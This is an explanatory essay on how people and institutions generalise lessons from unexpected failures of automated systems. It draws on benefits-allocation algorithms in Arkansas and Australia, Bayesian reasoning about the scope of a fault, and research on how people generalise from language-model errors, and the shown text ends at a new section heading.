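# How people and institutions generalise lessons from surprising failures of automated systems

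## What a surprising failure can teach

An automated system is a machine or program that decides or acts without a person directing each step, such as an autopilot, a language model or the software that sets welfare payments. When one fails in a way that nobody expected, the people in charge of it have to decide whether the lesson applies only to that case, to a class of similar cases, or to their trust in such systems generally. This question comes up in psychology, statistics, safety engineering and administrative law. The answer affects practical decisions, from which line of code an engineer rewrites to whether a court shuts a program down.

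A surprising failure is one that the people responsible thought very unlikely or had not considered. Surprise therefore depends on the person, and a flaw that surprises the head of a department may already be familiar to the nurse who fills in the forms.

### One failure, three lessons

In an invented example, a state pays for carers to visit disabled people at home. A nurse visits each claimant and fills in a form, and a program uses the answers to decide how many hours of care the claimant gets each week. One field asks how many people it takes to lift the claimant from bed to chair. Most answers are 0 or 1. For one woman with severe spasms, the nurse types "2+", meaning two people and, on bad days, a third. The program accepts only whole numbers in that field and converts anything else to 0, so it records her as needing no one to lift her. Her hours fall from 42 a week to 19. She rings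 the office, a clerk finds the entry, and the office restores her hours.

Before the launch, the office had run the program on 1,000 past claimants, and its awards had matched the nurses' own for 980 of them, or 98%. Nobody had thought about entries like "2+". The office could now draw any of three lessons:

1. Check the lifting field on every form before a letter goes out. This is a *case-specific rule*: it guards only against the failure that occurred.
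2. Check every field that someone fills in by hand. This is a *class-wide rule*, meant to guard against all failures with the same cause.
3. The program's measured accuracy does not hold for unusual claimants. This is a *general principle*, a claim about how far people can trust systems of a kind, or their own estimates of them.

The rule about the lifting field follows almost directly from the event, but the claim about accuracy takes more reasoning. If 20 of the 1,000 claimants in the trial had needs unusual enough for a nurse to write something out of the ordinary, the program could have got all 20 wrong and still scored 98%. That figure was a correct average, but it gave the office almost no information about this woman. Someone who accepts this reasoning still does not know which field to check next, but does know to worry about claimants with unusual needs.

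Because the woman lost hours, this was an *incident*, an event in which an automated system caused harm. If the clerk had caught the figure before the letter went out, it would have been a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not (some definitions of "incident" include near misses). The office could have learned the same three lessons from the near miss without any harm to the woman.

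Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care people received under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. An algorithm then began to calculate the hours from a survey, according to The Markup (2020). Many people lost hours at once, in several cases by mistake. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, kept a list of the absurdities he came across. One assessor had recorded no foot problems for a claimant because the claimant was an amputee. The answer was accurate but a poor guide to how much help an amputee needs. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the algorithm's outputs also varied wildly after small changes in the input, which is a reason to doubt that correcting any single field would have been enough.

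### Lessons too narrow and too broad

The *scope* of a lesson is the set of future situations people think it applies to. *Overgeneralising* means giving a lesson a wider scope than the evidence supports, and *undergeneralising* means giving it a narrower one.

A single lesson can be both too broad and too narrow. Suppose the benefits office adopts the rule of checking fields that someone fills in by hand. Its clerks now check dates of birth, although the program already rejects those in the wrong format. They do not check the entries that arrive electronically from hospitals, where "n/a" turns into 0 just as "2+" did. This happens because the office based the rule on what the failure looked like (a nurse typing) instead of what caused it (a program that turns anything unreadable into 0).

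Undergeneralising leads to repeated harm. If the office only checks the lifting field, the next claimant loses hours over an odd entry about eating. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron found that coders had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system in the mid-2000s, according to IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, and one result was that pregnant women were denied Medicaid. An official who fixed only that problem would have left most of the others in place. In Arkansas, the lawsuit revealed that the software vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes, as The Markup reported. A separate mistake in the coding of cerebral palsy had also lowered hours for hundreds of people, and fixing the diabetes calculation would not have exposed it.

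Harm can also return after a state replaces a faulty system. TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care* reports that Arkansas's replacement was technically simpler and found 30% of the people on the scheme ineligible for any care. Many of them lost their care immediately, before they could appeal. The account comes from the lawyers' side of the dispute, and they say they warned the state more than 20 times that such cuts were illegal. If the account is right, the state learned that one formula was bad but not that people need a chance to contest a cut before it takes effect, which would have protected them under either system.

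Overgeneralising from a failure can lead people to abandon a useful system. Suppose a minister hears about the woman's case, scraps the program and hands every decision back to the nurses. If the nurses differ from one another by more than the program erred, more claimants will get the wrong hours than before, but hardly anyone will notice because no single mistake will stand out.

The Arkansas case gives some idea of what stopping a system can involve, though it is not a clean test. In May 2018, the Associated Press (2018) reported, a county judge barred the state from using the formula, which covered about 8,000 people, until it announced rules for it, because it had not given adequate public notice. The state's lawyers then had to get the rules past the legislature, and two committees recommended against them. Officials, who wanted the formula back, argued that in the meantime they could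 neither allot hours to new enrollees nor reassess people already on the scheme. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that this affected more than 4,000 people. But nurses had set the hours until two years earlier, so the standstill came at least partly from the state having given up its old method. It was also never settled whether that method was worse. The state said that nurses' decisions were open to favouritism and arbitrariness, and claimants replied that there was no evidence of such bias. Without comparing a program with what would replace it, nobody can say whether abandoning it is an overreaction.

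### Cause, extent and response

People who argue over a failure often treat three questions as one, though each needs its own evidence: what caused the failure, how far that cause extends, and what to do about it.

In the invented case, the cause is a line of code that converts unreadable entries to 0. A stricter investigator might go further back, to the fact that nobody tested the form with the kinds of entries nurses actually write. To find how widespread the errors are, the clerks could search every stored form for entries that are not whole numbers, or nurses could reassess 200 claimants picked at random and count the wrong awards. The random sample would work even if nobody had found the line of code.

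The response to a failure depends on its cause and extent, and also on the consequences of each possible response. A *corrective action*, which is a change people make after a failure to prevent another, can be small even when the cause is widespread. Here, making the program stop and ask a person whenever it cannot read an entry would cover every field. Conversely, a fault in one field might justify switching off the whole program for a week, if a wrong value in that field could kill someone.

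Since November 2025 an algorithm, the Integrated Assessment Tool, has decided how much home-care funding older Australians receive, and assessors cannot change its result. After people complained, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. In *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), Clare Sullivan, chief executive of MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, argued that investigating complaints alone risked missing the central issue, the algorithm itself. People with an uncommon disease are in much the same position as the woman in the invented case, because any average over all claimants mostly describes other people.

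In October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and recommended a law allowing officials to substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). However, he had not checked the algorithm's results against clinical judgement and did not say how many people it had assessed wrongly. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. A Senate committee has since supported the Ombudsman's broader remedy in an interim report, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

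It is probably reasonable to recommend a response as broad as an override without knowing the extent of the problem. An override works even when nobody has identified the cause, and it leaves the algorithm running for everyone else. But it only helps if a person sees the bad result and recognises it as bad. It would take far more evidence of how often the algorithm errs to justify scrapping it.

The available numbers don't provide that evidence. Among the reviews that the Aged Care Guide tallied, 92 affirmed the decision and 132 varied it or set it aside, while claimants withdrew 215 and another 102 had no legal standing. So about 59% of the 224 rulings changed the original decision. But people ask for a review when they think the result is wrong, so that share could be high even if the algorithm did well for most claimants. It could also understate the problem if the frailest people never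 ask for a review.

The department had its own figures, including 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* raises a different doubt. The tool combines 11 validated instruments, each with its own error rate, and the errors compound. If each instrument were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right together only about 57% of the time (0.95^11). This is not an estimate of the tool's accuracy, because some errors would cancel out or make no difference to the funding, but it shows why good scores for the parts cannot replace a test of the whole. The article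 notes that no study has measured how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to need.

### Why the surprise matters

Surfing Complexity's *Operating effectively in high surprise mode* (2023), a post on a blog about software failures, describes an incident as software behaviour that harms the business and that, according to the engineers' mental models, should not be happening. On that description, the benefits office has two faults to find, the line of code and the office's belief that a 98% match in the trial meant a 98% chance of the right hours for each claimant. An engineer can quickly repair the code but leave the belief, and every other decision that rests on it, unchanged.

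If the office had expected 20 wrong awards in every 1,000 and had set up a telephone line to catch them, the woman's call would have been one of the 20, and the staff would have learned little from it. But they expected nothing of the kind, so the call counts against their estimate. A probability calculation is a better guide than intuition to how much it should count.

Researchers who study how organisations cope with the unexpected use a related distinction from Zvi Lanir. A *situational* surprise fits what people believe about how things work, even if nobody knew when it would come, while a *fundamental* surprise refutes those beliefs. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise* (Wears and Webb, 2011) describes a hospital where both happened at once. A network component broke and took down nearly all the computing for 67 hours. The hospital had been through a total outage 13 years before, so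 staff took this one for another hardware failure. But replacing the part did not bring the system back. Years earlier, an abandoned project had left behind modules that nobody knew about and had changed the permissions on the start-up files, so the IT staff could not restart the system.

The hospital's review produced 104 items, most of them local and technical. Only the IT unit took up the broader lesson, that its knowledge of its own system was incomplete and that it should expect further surprises. Wears and Webb thought both readings were valid, and they doubted whether doctors and nurses needed the deeper one, since clinicians have to cope with outages and can do little to prevent them. That seems right, so the proper scope of a lesson can differ between people in the same hospital. The distinction also limits what better monitoring can do. Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) concluded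 that big-data analytics may help complex systems adapt to situational surprises but not to fundamental ones. For example, a benefits office that tracked its error rate every week would notice a rise only in the kinds of error it had thought to count.

People can also easily forget how surprising a failure was, because once they know how something turned out, they overestimate how predictable it was, an effect called hindsight bias. Yudkowsky's *Hindsight bias* (2007) describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski based on a real lawsuit over a flood. Of the people given only the information available beforehand, 76% thought the flood too unlikely to call for precautions. Of those who knew the flood had happened, 57% judged the city negligent for taking none. Telling a third group to avoid hindsight bias made almost no difference (56%).

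Yudkowsky argues that this bias makes lessons too specific. Preventing the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 would have meant attending to every warning that looked as serious as the one about the O-rings, the seals that failed in the cold. That would have cost far more than fixing the seals, but people who look back see one obvious warning and one cheap precaution. After the attacks of September 11th 2001, American regulators banned box-cutters from aircraft. The essayist Nassim Taleb similarly claims that people learn facts and not rules. One reader objected, in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, that better organisation could have anticipated some mistakes and that hindsight is sometimes valid. The benefits office is a fair example, because an hour spent typing odd answers into the form would have exposed the fault without a general policy of chasing every conceivable danger.

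Still, in the week after the woman's call, the manager may well remember always having been uneasy about that form. The manager then forgets the estimate that failed and learns only to check one field. Roese and Vohs (2012) concluded in a review of the research that asking people to consider other ways an outcome might have come about can reduce hindsight bias. Yudkowsky's remedy is to write predictions down in advance. If the office had written before the launch that one claimant in 50 would get the wrong hours and that no group would fare worse than the rest, the woman's call would have been evidence against the second prediction, and the staff would have had a reason to look for other claimants who had been affected.

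## How much one failure should change belief

The benefits office can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to work out how far the woman's call should change what it believes about its program. The staff list the possible explanations for the failure. For each one, they write down its *prior*, which is how probable they thought it was before the failure, and its *likelihood*, which is how probable such a failure would have been if the explanation were true. They multiply the two figures, then divide each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1. Each result, the *posterior*, is how strongly they should now believe that explanation.

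### A worked example

Suppose the manager considers three explanations. The program may be sound except for a fault in the lifting field. It may be weak across all the fields that people fill in by hand. Or the office's accuracy estimates may be unreliable for the whole system, so that the 98% match in the trial is a poor guide to any part of it. The office and the figures below are fictional.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the first failure by now | Belief after one failure | Chance of the second failure | Belief after two failures |
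|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated fault | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Weakness in handwritten fields | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Unreliable accuracy estimates | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

For the first failure, the products are 0.009, 0.008 and 0.008, which add up to 0.025. Dividing each by that total gives 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. The manager's belief that any fault would be isolated should therefore fall from 90% to 36%, and belief in unreliable estimates should rise from 2% to 32%. These are large changes for one telephone call, but no explanation is far ahead. On these figures, a manager who only corrected the lifting field would be undergeneralising, but a minister who declared the whole program untrustworthy would be overgeneralising.

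The office can judge another part of the program without settling on one scope, by adding up its belief in every explanation that covers that part. The weakness in handwritten fields and the unreliable estimates both cover another handwritten field, so there is about a 64% chance that the trial result is misleading there. For a part with no handwriting, the chance is 32%.

Suppose the program miscalculates the date on which a man's award ends, and his visits stop a month early. No nurse typed that date, so a weakness in handwritten fields would not have made the failure more likely, and the failure's likelihood under that explanation falls to 0.01. After this second failure, the manager should be about 95% sure that the estimates are unreliable.

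The manager's belief moves fast because each failure was 40 times as probable if the estimates were unreliable as it was if the fault was isolated. Before the launch, the manager thought an isolated fault 45 times as probable as unreliable estimates (0.90 against 0.02). One failure therefore makes the two explanations almost equally probable, and a second makes unreliable estimates much more probable. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so the answer would be the same if all three were ten times smaller.

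Prior beliefs matter a good deal after one failure and less after two. A more trusting colleague might have started with only a 0.2% probability of unreliable estimates, and added the difference to the probability of an isolated fault. That colleague would put the probability of unreliable estimates at about 4% after the first failure and 65% after the second. If the two of them disagree the morning after the woman's call, it is probably about what each thought of the program beforehand.

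The 95% also depends on the two failures being independent under each explanation, so that the first does not make the second more likely. If one faulty software update caused both, the office's evidence is closer to that from one failure than from two.

Months without a failure are also evidence, though weak. Suppose that after the woman's call the office goes as long without an unrelated failure as it had before. The chance of this was 99% if the fault was isolated or confined to handwritten fields, and 60% if the estimates were unreliable. Belief in unreliable estimates falls from 32% to 22%, and it takes seven such periods to bring it back below 2%. So suspicion should fade more slowly than it rose, at least when failures are rare under every explanation.

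An office should also change its belief more if it had thought the failure less likely. Suppose two offices each see a 2% chance that their estimates are unreliable, and a 40% chance of a failure if they are. If the estimates are reliable, the chance of a failure is 1 in 100 for the first office and 1 in a million for the second. After a failure, the first office should be 45% sure that its estimates are unreliable, and the second more than 99.9% sure.

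*Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg on the risks of particle-physics experiments, makes the general point that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. An assessor therefore has to allow for errors in the theory, the model and the arithmetic. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10^-40, and notes that when an estimate is very low, an error in it is much more likely than the disaster. Some tiny probabilities are still reliable. Lottery operators rely on odds longer than one in a million, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, and they can do so because they know exactly how the draw works. The benefits office had only a trial on 1,000 past claimants, so it should have assigned a higher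 prior probability to being wrong.

### Where the failures fall

The manager can calculate some of the likelihoods from the number of situations each hypothesis covers, instead of judging them. Suppose the office divides the program's work into 100 situations, 10 of which involve handwritten fields, and failures reach the office at random from the situations where the program fails. If the program fails only in those 10, each had a 1 in 10 chance of being the situation behind a reported failure. If it fails in all 100, each had a 1 in 100 chance. For *n* failures, the likelihood is 1/|h|^n, where |h| is the number of situations that hypothesis *h* covers.

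One failure among the 10 therefore favours the narrow hypothesis by 10 to 1, and two favour it by 100 to 1, because (1/10)² is 100 times (1/100)². Psychologists call this the *size principle*. If the program failed everywhere, it would be an odd coincidence for both observed failures to land in the same small group.

The size principle is part of a model of generalisation that Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths published in 2001. In *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) treat that model as a leading example of its kind, but note that it differs in important ways from the leading models of how people sort things into categories, a closely related problem. So it is safer to treat the size principle as an account of what follows from certain assumptions than as a description of how people think.

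One consequence is that repeated failures of the same kind should narrow a lesson. If ten claimants ring and all ten have odd entries in the lifting field, the office has more reason to worry about that field and less reason to think the fault extends to others. Failures far apart widen the lesson, and the man's award date ruled out any explanation confined to handwriting. (The sums treat all 100 situations as equally hard. A model of task difficulty would let a failure at an easy task count for more.)

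The value of a second failure as evidence depends heavily on how failures reach the office. Suppose that after the first call the clerks search only handwritten fields and find a second error in one of them. They would have found it there whether the program failed in 10 situations or in 100, so its location is not evidence for either and the ratio is 1 to 1. Complaints are partly selected too, since a claimant who loses hours will probably ring and one who gains hours probably won't. Before the staff decide that a fault is confined to one place, they should check whether they have looked anywhere else. If they have, even one correct result outside the 10 would rule out the idea that the program fails in all 100.

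Priors can also override the size principle. If the manager had thought a universal fault 100 times as probable as one confined to handwriting, two failures would only make the explanations equally probable. The explanation "every handwritten field except the one about diet" covers 9 situations instead of 10, so the size principle alone slightly favours it, by about 1.2 to 1. Nobody should prefer it, because it is hard to see how a programmer would produce a fault with that exception.

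### Learning how far faults usually spread

The manager's sense of how faults behave could come partly from earlier faults. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, explain how a few cases can teach a learner what kind of generalisation to make. They start from a 1955 example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white. The person then draws one black marble from a new bag. That marble alone would be weak evidence about the rest, but the earlier bags make it reasonable to conclude that all the marbles in the new bag are black.

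In a *hierarchical* model, the learner has beliefs at more than one level. The lower level covers the colours in each bag, and the higher level covers bags in general, including how uniform they tend to be and what mix of colours they have overall. The learner updates both levels at once with Bayes' rule. After 20 bags, ten all black and ten all white, if one black marble is drawn from a new bag, the model predicts that about 99% of the marbles in that bag are black. A model that cannot learn about bags in general predicts 75%.

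People seem to make similar distinctions. In a 1983 experiment, Richard Nisbett and colleagues asked participants to imagine meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but estimated that far fewer were obese, and many explained that skin colour varies little within a tribe while weight varies a lot. Kemp and colleagues used this experiment to test their model. After learning from 20 invented tribes with the same pattern, the model treated one member of a new tribe as almost as informative about skin colour as 20 members, but it needed many more to conclude that most of the tribe were obese.

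Young children can learn something about categories in general from only eight objects. Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds the names of four made-up categories, using two objects for each that shared only their shape. Later the researchers showed the children an object from a new category and asked them to pick another of the same kind out of three. The children chose the one with the matching shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a second experiment. Kemp and colleagues got the same general pattern from their model, but the model also predicts that children should succeed without hearing names, as long as they understand which objects belong together. In the experiment, children trained without names failed to extend the rule to new categories.

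The benefits office can use past faults in its programs to judge how far a new one is likely to extend. If earlier faults nearly always affected every field of the same type, one bad field is good evidence that the others of that type are bad too. The evidence is much weaker if earlier faults were mostly confined to the fields where they appeared.

The model may also help in deciding how to investigate failures. Kemp and colleagues gave it 64 marbles spread over different numbers of single-colour bags. It became most confident that bags in general were uniform in colour when it was given two marbles from each of 32 bags. It learned much less from 32 marbles from each of two bags, and nothing about uniformity from one marble from each of 64 bags. If this carries over to faults, an office that records 64 failures and repairs each without looking for a second case will never find out how far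 its faults spread. It would do better to take 32 failures and check one similar situation for each. This extrapolates from a simulation with marbles, but the reason is general, because a single observation can't show whether things of the same kind vary.

### Acting on an unlikely explanation

The office's decision depends on costs as well as beliefs. Suppose unreliable estimates would cause $500,000 worth of wrong cuts in a year. Ringing every claimant before a cut would cost $10,000 and catch half of the wrong cuts. Scrapping the program and going back to nurses would cost $200,000, including the harm from the nurses' mistakes, and would prevent all the program's wrong cuts. The table gives the average cost of each choice, ignoring any harm from narrower faults.

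| Response | No failure yet (2% belief in unreliable estimates) | After one failure (32%) | After two failures (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | $10,000 | $160,000 | $475,000 |
| Ring before every cut | $15,000 | $90,000 | $247,500 |
| Scrap the program | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

After one failure the office should start calling people, even though the estimates are probably fine. The calls cost $10,000 and would save $250,000 if the estimates were unreliable, so they are worth making if the chance of that is above 4%. Even the trusting colleague, who is about 96% sure that the estimates are sound, should just about agree to them. Scrapping the program becomes the cheapest choice only when the chance that the estimates are unreliable is above 76%, which takes a second failure.

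The staff can therefore adopt a broad precaution without drawing a broad lesson from the failure. It would help to record which they have done, because a successor who finds the rule about telephone calls may otherwise take it as proof that the program was bad, or drop the rule because nobody ever proved that it was.

This reasoning can justify too much spending. Almost any warning has some small chance of being serious, and an office that spent $10,000 on each of 100 such warnings would spend $1 million. Yudkowsky made the same point about the warnings before the *Challenger* accident.

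The office can often gather better evidence first. Suppose 2% of claimants have the wrong hours if the trial figure is right, and 10% if it is unreliable. Nurses reassess 200 claimants chosen at random. If they find 4 wrong awards, the result favours the trial figure by about 28,000 to 1. If they find 15, it favours the higher rate by more than 4,000 to 1. Either result would settle an argument between the manager and the trusting colleague. Ten wrong awards would barely favour either rate, and the office would need a larger sample.

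### Which class a case belongs to

A reader could fairly ask where the 2% prior came from. The manager could look up how often programs turn out worse than their trials suggested, but the rate would depend on whether the manager counted the office's own programs, everything from the same vendor, or every state's benefits software. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses a rodeo to show how a probability estimate for one person depends on the group used to calculate it. Of 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten attendees were Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three were Canadian, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The estimated chance that he sneaked in is 99% based on all attendees, 10% based on the Scouts and about 33% based on the Canadians.

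We can tell from the counts that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only 10 people paid in total, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. Real evidence rarely gives such a definite answer, but the example shows why a Bayesian would rather use everything known about a case than pick one class for it.

The reference class problem remains when no more information is available. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that part of it disappears if every probability is relative to some condition, because Alfred then has no single true probability. But he concedes that people still have to work out which condition to rely on.

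Roth and Tolbert also concede that data cannot settle a dispute over a single case, but argue that it can settle disputes over many. Suppose one clerk thinks claimants with hospital entries have a 2% chance of getting the wrong hours, and another thinks 12%. Neither can refute the other about one claimant, but nurses can reassess 500 of them and count how many got the wrong hours. The true rate must be at least 5 percentage points from one of the two forecasts, so the count will show that at least one clerk is wrong. That clerk corrects the forecast, and the two look for other groups on which they disagree. Each correction reduces the average squared error of a forecast, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end, with two forecasts that seldom differ by much.

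However, this requires a lot of data. In Roth and Tolbert's worked example, two models come to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases after roughly 34,000 outcomes. The Arkansas formula covered about 8,000 people. Australia has more than 200,000 aged-care assessments, but they would be usable only if someone had independently worked out the right funding for each person. No office has thousands of past programs from which to learn how often trials mislead, so the prior for the whole system is still partly a judgement.

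Anyone who puts failures into classes also has to decide which similarities count. The "2+" entry was an answer typed by a nurse, an entry that contained a plus sign, a statement about lifting, and a value that the program could not read. Each description puts the failure in a different class. The size principle helps in comparing a class of 10 with a class of 100, but not in choosing between two classes of 10 that both include everything that has gone wrong. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" because he thought it was a poor explanation.

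Goodman's best-known example concerns emeralds. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first claim implies that emeralds not examined before that date are green, and the second implies that they are blue.

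This is less fanciful in software, where a program that stores the year as two digits can be right every day until the century ends. A Bayesian has to reply that the difference lies in the priors, which locates the assumption but doesn't justify it. But the benefits office, unlike someone looking at emeralds, can run tests that would come out differently depending on which description is correct. A clerk can send an unreadable entry by computer instead of by hand, or type a plus sign into a field that accepts one. Reading the code would be quicker. Earlier faults help too, because a hierarchical model can learn from them which sorts of description have picked out real faults. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that someone must still supply the prior at the top level, which they hope to make so simple that nobody would object to it.

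### Causes that nobody listed

Bayes' rule divides belief only among the explanations being considered. If the true cause is missing, the posteriors still add up to 1, so the office can be 95% sure of something false. For example, the program might be fine and a clerk with a grudge might have been altering records. The woman's lost hours and the man's early end date would both look like evidence of unreliable estimates, so neither would expose the clerk.

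One reply is to reserve some probability for causes not on the list. Suppose the manager had reserved 1% for "something else", taken from the isolated fault, and guessed that each failure would then have a 50% chance. After two failures, belief in something else would be about 43%, and belief in unreliable estimates would be 55% instead of 95%. The weak point is the 50%, since nobody can say how probable a failure would be under a cause nobody has thought of. *Probing the Improbable* recommends using testable predictions to expose a flawed argument. The office could predict that if its estimates are unreliable, the random sample will contain about 20 wrong awards. If the sample has 4, the manager should start looking for an explanation not on the list.

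Another reply is to let the model add categories as it learns. In a second version, Kemp and colleagues did not fix the number of kinds in advance. The model favoured few kinds but always left some chance that the next item belonged to a new one. (Psychologists use a similar idea in latent-cause inference, where a learner groups events by their possible hidden causes.) With the setting they used, the chance of a new kind is one in three for the second item and about 5% for the tenth. An office that sorted its faults this way would still allow, after nine faults, about a 5% chance that the next was of a new kind.

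A model can handle new values of a feature only if its designers chose to record that feature. The model could handle shapes it had never seen because its designers had decided to record shape. If the benefits office records the field, the date and the nurse for each fault, a model can accommodate a new field or a new nurse, but it cannot connect two faults that both began when the vendor changed its subcontractor, because the office has not been recording subcontractors.

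## From one error to the rest of what a system does

The benefits office could use Bayes' rule to decide how much one wrong entry should make it doubt the rest of the program. Most people who watch an automated system fail instead form an impression of what else it will get wrong, without calculating. Several research groups have run experiments on how people form these impressions and when the impressions mislead them.

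### Giving up on a system after a mistake

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey argued that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err", which they called *algorithm aversion*. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) write that people stop using fairly simple algorithmic tools after even minor mistakes, and penalise the tools more harshly than they would a human adviser.

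The habit is an error only if the algorithm was still better than its replacement. It can be reasonable to judge a program's mistake more harshly than a nurse's. A nurse who misreads one form may read the next correctly, but the program will turn every "2+" into 0 until somebody changes the code, so one error by the program can be evidence of the same error in many other claimants' cases. People also tend to expect more of machines, so they give a machine's failure more weight.

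In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and the score of a partner, who was either another person or a language model. On average, workers who never learned the true scores estimated that the language model scored 3.0 points higher than they did, and that another person scored 0.8 points higher.

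The other two-thirds of the workers saw the true scores after every set. The researchers had chosen language models about as accurate as the human partners on each topic. These workers adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people, and the less accurate ones about 0.2 points higher.

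This is nearly the opposite of algorithm aversion, because the workers watched language models make mistakes for 16 rounds and still slightly overrated them. One likely reason is that they only estimated scores and could not drop their partner, and someone can rate a system highly but still refuse to depend on it.

Other researchers have found people favouring algorithms over human judgement (*algorithm appreciation*) or accepting automated advice too readily (*automation bias*). According to Anthis and colleagues, reliance depends on whether the task seems objective, whether people can override the algorithm, and whether the algorithm is described as a novice or an expert. Much of the evidence comes from tools that made a simple choice, such as whether a product was defective, and Anthis and colleagues consider it unclear how far the findings extend to systems that produce text or code.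 People do not always turn against a machine that errs, so it is more useful to ask which other tasks they think an error affects.

### Which beliefs one answer changes

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for the estimate again. They use the term *human generalisation function* for how people get from one answer to a belief about another.

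The survey drew on 79 tasks from two standard tests of language models, covering subjects such as mathematics, law and literature. In a pilot, the researchers paired questions at random, and for most pairs respondents' estimates did not change. People seem to change their estimates only when they see a connection between the two questions. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, gives them no reason to think better of a model's arithmetic.

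The researchers then trained a program to find the pairs most likely to change people's beliefs, and collected 18,972 examples by asking mainly about those pairs. The examples are therefore good evidence of which connections people draw, but they exaggerate how often people draw a connection at all.

Those connections were fairly predictable. The researchers trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, on the survey answers. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the model's earlier answer was right did so 60% of the time.

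BERT also predicted that failures would affect beliefs more often than successes. For 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a change in belief was 46% if the earlier answer was wrong and 32% if it was right. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour barely affected beliefs about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong one probably would have.

These beliefs matter because people use them to decide which jobs to give a system. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students usually learn earlier. B is at least as good as A on every question. But a user who sees B solve the advanced problems may trust it with all of mathematics, while using A only for arithmetic. With 100 questions of each kind, A would get all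 100 of its questions right, and B would get 200 of its 300 right.

B has still produced twice as many right answers as A, the weaker model, so the user is worse off with B only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. If the harm and the good are equal, B's 200 right and 100 wrong answers are worth the same as A's 100 right ones.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models under different assumptions about how much harm a mistake does. If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, a model is worth using whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a mistake does 99 times as much harm, the model must be more than 99% likely to be right. At the 50% setting, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest (0.466). At the 99% setting, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4 (0.392 against 0.379). The researchers concluded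 that larger models can give people false confidence.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. At the 99% setting, almost all the weight falls on questions that a model got wrong, so both scores mean that people's expected confidence in those wrong answers was a little above 60%. The two models differed by only a point or two, in a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The confidence figures were BERT's predictions of what people would believe, and nobody in the survey chose which questions to give to a model. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the ranking is no guide to current models.

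The argument about models A and B doesn't depend on any particular model. Qi and Wang (2026) reach a related conclusion using only mathematics in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. They consider a worker who divides limited time among projects with an AI's help. If the worker judges the AI accurately, a more capable AI raises total output, because the worker can spend less time on each project and finish more of them. A worker who overestimates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a more capable AI reduces total output. Underestimating the AI only makes the gains smaller.

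Qi and Wang also cite a 2025 field experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster, but worked 19% more slowly with them. Afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them time. AI tools have improved since then, but the experiment suggests that experience alone may not correct a belief about a system, perhaps because people rarely see how the same work would have gone without it.

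### Failing at something easy

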